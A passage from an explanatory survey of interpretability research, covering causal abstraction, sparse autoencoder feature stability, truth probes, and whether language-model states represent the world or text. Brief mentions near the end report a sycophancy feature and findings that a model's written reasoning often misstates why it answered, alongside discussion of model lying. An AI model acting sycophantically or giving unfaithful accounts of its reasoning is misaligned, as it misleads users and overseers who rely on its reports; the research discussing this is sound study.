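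Sutter and colleagues tested their maps this way. The learned map did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It had apparently fitted the training names, so its failure to generalise is a good reason to reject it. Requiring generalisation rules out maps that memorise, but not maps that simply recode the activations. It also doesn't distinguish adding $a$ and $b$ first from adding $b$ and $c$ first in the network that holds all three, because both accounts work for any numbers.

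Geiger and colleagues describe a harder case for anyone who uses reversible maps to identify representations. Suppose a system works out whether the shapes match and separately calculates the final answer directly from all four pictures. We can always deduce from these two results whether the faces match. For example, if the shapes match and the final answer is yes, the faces must match too. A reversible map can therefore turn this system into one that compares the faces as a separate step. But we would hesitate to say the system succeeds because it represents that the faces match, since it never uses that comparison to reach its answer. Geiger and colleagues attribute this hesitation to our sense of what makes a good explanation.

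The choice of explanation also affects whether a state can be wrong. Suppose a network compares faces correctly except for one unusual pair, which it treats as a match. If we say that a state stands for "these faces match", the state is mistaken about that pair. But an algorithm with a special exception for the pair fits the network better, and under that explanation no state is mistaken. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on prioritising some explanations that fit less exactly, for instance because they are simpler. Someone who favours teleosemantics could also judge the state mistaken, but on the grounds that training rewarded the network for detecting matches and not for making the exception.

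#### Settling for several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider the practical response of accepting several explanations as long as they help people predict or control the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their method partly on these grounds when Makelov and colleagues argued that it produced illusions. This approach is harmless for the ticket network, because people who think in terms of adults and children and people who think in terms of group size will predict the same bills and the same effects of changing them.

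Disabling a unit in one circuit may not stop the XOR network from computing XOR, because another circuit may still do it. Anyone trying to stop it needs to know what the whole network depends on, and they can't learn this from 85 circuits that each work alone. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter test, in which researchers must also account for the parts they leave out. This would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, but it can't settle how to describe the parts that remain. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough either, because they found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

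We can leave such choices open if we only want to control a network, but not if we want to know what a state represents. "At least one input is 1" and "neither input is 1" are different contents, even if it makes no practical difference which one we assign to a unit.

### Comparing explanations without stating them

Even if several explanations fit one network, it may be possible to find out whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a measure for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two explanations as equivalent if exactly the same networks could implement both, so they compare whole collections of networks.

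For each of two models, they generate variants by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a variant of the first model has activations more like the first model's than like the second's, and they run the same check with a variant of the second model. They judge likeness by how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two models work in the same way, each check should come out "yes" about half the time. If they work differently, the answer should nearly always be "yes". With $s$ yes answers in $n$ rounds of two checks, the score is

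$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Models that work the same way should have about one "yes" per round and a score near 1, while models that work differently should have about two per round and a score near 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested the measure on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They built the networks from six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. Networks built from the same program scored high. Scores within the sorting group averaged 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure also picked up the broader similarity among sorting programs.

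They then applied it to language models doing the same kind of name task that Sutter and colleagues used. Comparisons averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

The method still faces the problem of multiple circuits, because Sun and Toneva had to rely on that earlier research to know which parts of the language models didn't matter when generating variants. The measure of similarity also ignores any difference that a linear function can undo. It would count the activations of the two ticket networks as the same, since $A$ converts one set into the other. That is reasonable if we want to ignore recodings, but it would hide the entanglement that makes one network harder to modify.

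### Do the same features come back?

In all these studies, a person chose the gates or variables to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* learns its own list of parts from a network's activations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it consists of an encoder that turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $z$, most of which are zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from the list. Researchers call each number on the list, together with its direction in the space of activations, a *feature*. A typical training objective is to minimise

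$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Even if an autoencoder rebuilds the activations accurately, its features may not be the ones the network uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose every family in the ticket network's data has as many adults as children. An autoencoder could then rebuild the activations perfectly with one feature for adult-and-child pairs, and nothing in the data would show that the theatre charges for adults and children separately.

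Paulo and Belrose tested whether different training runs find the same features. They trained two autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Since features have no fixed order, a program matched each feature in one autoencoder with a different partner in the other, choosing the pairs so that they were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoders or decoders, and if its directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (A similarity of 1 means identical directions, and 0 means perpendicular ones.)

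By this standard, only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, larger autoencoders reduced it, and the type of autoencoder also affected it. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% of features shared between runs, but they used smaller autoencoders of a more stable type.

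Features that recurred in more runs were easier to interpret on average, but some that didn't recur also had clear meanings. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the list of features from one run is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete inventory of what the model uses. Their results don't rule out definite features in the model, though, because the variation could come from the autoencoder's training, which can settle on many different solutions.

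Features match more often when autoencoders are trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. An autoencoder trained on only 5 million tokens could rebuild activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. But in one set of autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features met a strict standard for a match at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. An autoencoder's ability to rebuild activations is therefore poor evidence that it has found stable features.

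Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on different shares of the data will eventually agree on their features if training finds the best solution and there is only one best set of features, apart from their order. The second condition is the point in question, so the theorem can't be used to show that a network has a single correct list of features.

Other work suggests that the runs are more alike than a count of matching features implies. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found that the features of different autoencoders span similar spaces, even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstructing the activations, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across runs. In that case, much of the difference between runs would be like the choice between "adults and children"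 and "group size and surplus", which describe the same plane of activations using different axes.

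## Attributing content and belief to language models

A linear probe can read a city's rough location from a language model's activations. If researchers find the directions that carry this information and show that changing them changes the model's answers, they might call these directions a "location feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model and for the property it supposedly represents. The name can therefore make it look as if finding the directions also settled what they represent. They could represent where Paris is, or patterns in what people write about Paris.

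### Cities, or words about cities

The doubt is greatest for models that receive only text. Williams discusses a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually breaks the connection and answers one of the speakers itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way of connecting the signals with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a model trained only on text doesn't understand language either.

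Relations among a model's states could match relations among cities without any direct contact, but this structural correspondence is not enough to make the states represent the cities, as the frog and the asteroids showed. Word statistics already contain a rough map, so states that match patterns in text will match the cities as a side effect. Williams therefore applies the same two requirements as for the frog: the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the ones among the cities themselves.

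There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to relations between their internal representations. In 2024 Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector at certain layers. To simplify, suppose a layer codes France as (2, 1) and Paris as (2, 4), a difference of (0, 3). Adding (0, 3) to the code for Poland, (5, 1), gives (5, 4), which could be the code for Warsaw. The researchers took the vector from the Polish question and added it while a model was processing "China", which pushed the model towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

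Whether success depends on the world is harder to determine. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name capitals, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict how people complete a sentence about Poland's capital, because people still write "Warsaw".

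Williams suggests an experiment using countries that people mention more often with another city than with the capital. People probably mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or these common pairings, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

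Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They trained probes to read a city's coordinates from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations away from the values that fitted the true coordinates. This made the models much worse at naming each city's country. Pushing the activations toward those values helped only slightly. Williams objects that the researchers didn't test a rival correspondence between the activations and text. They also counted true answers as successes, although these models had learned only to predict words.

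Even the full experiment would rule out only crude patterns in text. To predict words well, a model has to capture what people write after "the capital of Australia is", which is usually "Canberra", however often Sydney appears elsewhere. This finer pattern matches the real capital of nearly every country. An adjustment that makes the model fit the pattern better will therefore usually make it fit the facts better too, except where writers are often wrong or the world has changed.

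### What training rewards

On a teleosemantic theory, what training selected the state to do might determine which of the two readings is right. Language models did not evolve, but Landau and Keren suggest that this need not matter on Shea's version of the theory, which counts learning as a form of selection. A trained model has the weights it does because earlier adjustments reduced its errors.

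The difficulty is to say what counted as an error. Developers begin with *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 90% of the texts that contain "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 10% with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of $q$ and "Sydney" the rest, its average error is

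$$-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q).$$

The average error is lowest, at about 0.33, when $q=0.9$. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has an average error of 0.47, so further training would lower that probability.

Williams concludes that pre-training gives a model the task of producing probable text, whether or not the text is true. One could reply that the world shaped the model through the text, just as food shaped the frog through patterns of light, since most writers name Canberra as Australia's capital because it is the capital. But pre-training rewards a model for predicting a popular mistake, whereas a frog that caught pellets went hungry. This difference is a good reason to think that the model's overall task concerns text.

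A state inside the model could still be about the world. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first work out the correct capital and then select a plausible wrong answer. The state it used in the first step would be about capitals, even though its only task was to predict words.

In other cases a state seems to concern the text even when researchers describe it as a model of the world. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron indicated whether a review was positive, as accurately as the best methods of the time, and setting its value made the network write either positive or negative reviews. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the neuron as a model of the reviewer's state of mind. But suppose a seller pays a reviewer to praise a kettle she hates.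 The next characters depend on her praise, so a neuron that tracked her real opinion would make the predictions worse. If success determines content, the neuron represents the tone of the review rather than the reviewer's opinion.

After pre-training, many models learn from human feedback. People choose the better answer in each pair, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to adjust the model. Williams argues that if people reject answers for being false, this training can give the model the task of answering truthfully. Some of the model's states would then be more likely to have the function of matching the world.

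But people can only reject answers that they believe are false. If most of them think Sydney is the capital, they will train the model to say so. We could therefore describe the model's task as telling the truth, pleasing the people who judge its answers, or getting a high score from the network that imitates them. All three descriptions fit the model's history, just as "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" both fitted the frog's. The case for real-world content is stronger for a model that controls a robot. To clean up a spilled drink, it has to find the sponge, and predicting how people write about sponges won't be enough.

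### What a deflationary reading would grant

A deflationary reading accepts the experimental results but claims less about content. On Egan's view, for instance, the model really does add vectors, and this explains how it gets from "Poland" to "Warsaw", but saying that the vectors represent places is a gloss for readers who want to know how the model answers geography questions. A linguist studying the same vectors might describe them as representing patterns of word use, and we would not need to decide which description was right. The drawback is that a model whose answer is out of date is mistaken only relative to the geographical gloss.

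Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the idea that states have content but proposes a broad notion of attitudes that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly accept that current systems can support "as-if" descriptions in terms of goals, memory or inference, but treat whether a system has understanding or consciousness as a separate question.

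Chalmers also suggests a kind of content that may suit a model trained only on text. Hilary Putnam argued that if the liquid that people on another planet called "water" weren't H₂O, their word would refer to something different from ours. Two models trained on identical texts from the two planets could have identical weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which liquid each model's states were about. Chalmers proposes that interpreters can often use a description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here". Similarly, a state might represent Paris as the city that people call "Paris" and that lies north of Lyon. This content is about the world, but it uses only information that text can supply.

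### Memorised answers

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman argues that memorizing sentences can't fully explain how language models complete them. If it did, a model might complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" merely because it had processed that sentence many times, and its weights might contain nothing that deserves to be called a representation. The alternative Yetman considers is a *look-up table*, which stores a list of inputs and the output for each. Such a table can only return the outputs it stores, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

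Yetman therefore looks for models that succeed on inputs unlike those in their training. One is the Othello network, which made legal moves in games that began with an opening missing from its training data. Another is a GPT model that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested on colours. They gave it 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, such as (255, 165, 0) with "orange", all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. They then changed every code in a way that preserved the relations among the colours. The new pairs were probably not in the model's training data, but it scored 36%.

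Yetman infers that the model had learned the structure of the colours, but a memorised table could explain more of this result than Yetman allows. Suppose the change moves each number in a code one place to the left and the first number to the end, so orange becomes (165, 0, 255). A model that had memorised an ordinary colour chart could work out the change from the examples, reverse it and look up (255, 165, 0). This would still be mimicry, with a translation step before the lookup. Yetman's main conclusion still holds, because such a model would be doing more than looking things up, but the experiment wouldn't show that it stored the colours in a structured space rather than as a list.

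A critic could also suggest a looser kind of table. Yetman describes an English-French translator that groups words by the pairs of letters they share. It has stored *chaton* for "kitten", and when it is first given "kitty", it produces the same answer because the spelling is similar. Yetman replies that the groups themselves represent features of the input. That is fair, but those features concern spelling, so the translator would have no representation of cats. Yetman deliberately leaves open what models represent, so a critic can accept the argument and still maintain that every representation in a language model is about text.

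Yetman also accepts that flexible behaviour doesn't prove that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, or may just have a habit of turning right that happened to work. The better evidence from Othello is therefore that when researchers altered the network's record of a disc, its moves changed to match the altered record.

Memorising something doesn't prevent it from having content either. A pupil who has learned a list of capitals by heart can believe something false about Poland. A representation differs from a mere effect of the text in what it does. If the training texts had named a different capital, the weights that produce "Warsaw" would have been different, and so would the model's answer. The weights that make a model favour long sentences are also an effect of its training, and they may influence how it answers a question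 about Poland, but they would have been much the same. As with the hypnotised man at the magic show, this separates information about a subject from other effects of the same history. It doesn't yet show that the information is about Poland rather than about what people write.

It also matters how widely a model can use what it has stored. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model's weights so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". According to Chalmers, such a model would also advise someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed more than one memorised sentence, but it didn't give the model everything we would expect of a person who believed the tower was in Rome.

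### From concepts to beliefs

A *propositional attitude* is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing it, supposing it or wanting it to be true. Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a model isn't enough to identify its attitudes. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans, and researchers find that the model's concepts of a certain ethnic group, loans and refusal are all active. The model may contain the information that banks often refuse loans to this group, or it may have the goal of refusing them. To tell which, researchers need to know how the concepts combine into a proposition and what attitude the model has towards it.

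Most current methods identify only concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this feature may not represent a concept, since a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

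In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find people's names in a passage, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover a whole proposition, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). But the method doesn't show whether the model accepts that Greg lives in Italy or is only keeping track of a story.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active from those that aren't. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He locates such standing beliefs in a network's weights and active judgments in its activations. A probe of the activations can therefore miss a belief that the current input doesn't activate.

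In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for identifying a model's beliefs with an internal state:

- *Accuracy*: the state should mostly be right on subjects where we expect the model to be well informed.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts should fit together, so a statement and its negation shouldn't both count as probable.
- *Uniformity*: it should code truth in the same way across subjects, from cities to chemistry.
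- *Use*: the model should rely on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Coherence is too weak alone. Imagine a state that marks each statement as true or false according to a world exactly like ours, except that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Its verdicts would never contradict each other, but it would be wrong about Holmes. Simple tests of coherence let through even stranger states. If $c(p)$ is the probability that a sensible state gives to a statement $p$, then

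$$c(p)+c(\text{not }p)=1.$$

Replacing every $c(p)$ with $1-c(p)$ leaves the sum at 1, so this test can't distinguish a state that marks truths from one that marks falsehoods. Measuring accuracy can distinguish them, but only on statements whose truth the researchers already know. Even an accurate state might be tracking something that merely tends to accompany truth.

Uniformity would help with this problem, because a probe that found a uniform code for truth could be used on subjects where nobody knows the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to have it only partially. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Dennett, for instance, could attribute a belief to a model because doing so predicted its behaviour, even if researchers never found a single code for truth.

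### Probes for truth

*Representation in large language models* describes a serious problem that the same two researchers had already found with probes for truth. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters, using six sets of true and false statements. The probes classified between 72% and 97% of the statements correctly, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases below chance. Adding other negated statements to the training data didn't solve the problem. The researchers concluded that the probes had probably detected something that accompanied truth in the original sets.

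A probe could do worse than chance. Suppose, for example, that one activation, $m$, is 1 when the city and country in a statement belong together and −1 when they don't. Another, $n$, is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

| Statement | $m$ | $n$ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | No |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | −1 | No |
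| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | Yes |

A probe trained on plain statements can classify them all correctly by reading $m$, but it will then misclassify every negated statement. Truth is the product $m\times n$, which no linear probe can calculate from these two activations. Similarly, no linear probe could calculate the colour of an Othello disc from whose turn it was and whose disc it was. If a later layer multiplies $m$ and $n$, a linear probe could succeed there.

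*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Probes trained on plain factual statements distinguished true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement. The early layers may therefore represent whether the parts of a statement belong together, while the middle layers also account for the "not".

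How well a probe generalises may depend on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the conclusion drawn from LLaMA and hypothesises that a probe's ability to generalise depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Whether the layer or the model is responsible, one failure on negated statements is weak evidence that language models in general have no linear code for truth. Garg's probes for truth also passed a demanding test on Spanish translations.

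Passing these tests doesn't show that a probe has found what the *model* takes to be true. Researchers label the training statements according to the facts, and on familiar subjects the facts, the usual claims in text and the model's own answers nearly always agree, so the probe could be tracking any of the three. Cases where the model is consistently wrong are more informative. Suppose it always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the probe also classifies that statement as true, it may be detecting a false belief. If the probe classifies it as false, the activations contain better information than the model uses in its answers, but calling that information the model's belief would need further support.

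### "The model knows this is false"

Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a researcher claims that the model knows this is false. The model can know this only if the statement is false, which it is. The researcher also needs evidence that the model was treating the statement as false when it answered. A probe can supply part of this evidence if it has worked on new subjects and negated statements, and has done better than a classifier that uses only the wording.

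An intervention should then show that the model uses the state the way a person uses a belief. If researchers change the state so that it marks "Sydney is the capital" as true, the change should affect both the model's answer when asked if the sentence is true and its answers to related questions, such as which city to visit to see the national parliament. The edited model that sent people to Rome but couldn't name a tower there shows why one changed answer isn't enough.

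Chalmers takes a stable wrong answer from a model to suggest a false belief. If the answer depends on how someone asks the question, he thinks the model may be making different judgments on different occasions, so evidence from one conversation wouldn't support a general claim about what it knows. An admission in the model's written reasoning isn't decisive either. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which found that such reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer.

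Even strong evidence that the model treats the statement as false wouldn't show that the model was lying. It could be writing dialogue for a character who is bad at geography, and a probe might give the same reading in either case. To call the answer a lie, the researcher would also need evidence about the model's goal, and Chalmers notes that probes for truth don't obviously extend to goals. With only a successful probe, the researcher can say that the activations distinguish this statement from true ones, but not yet that the model knows it is false.
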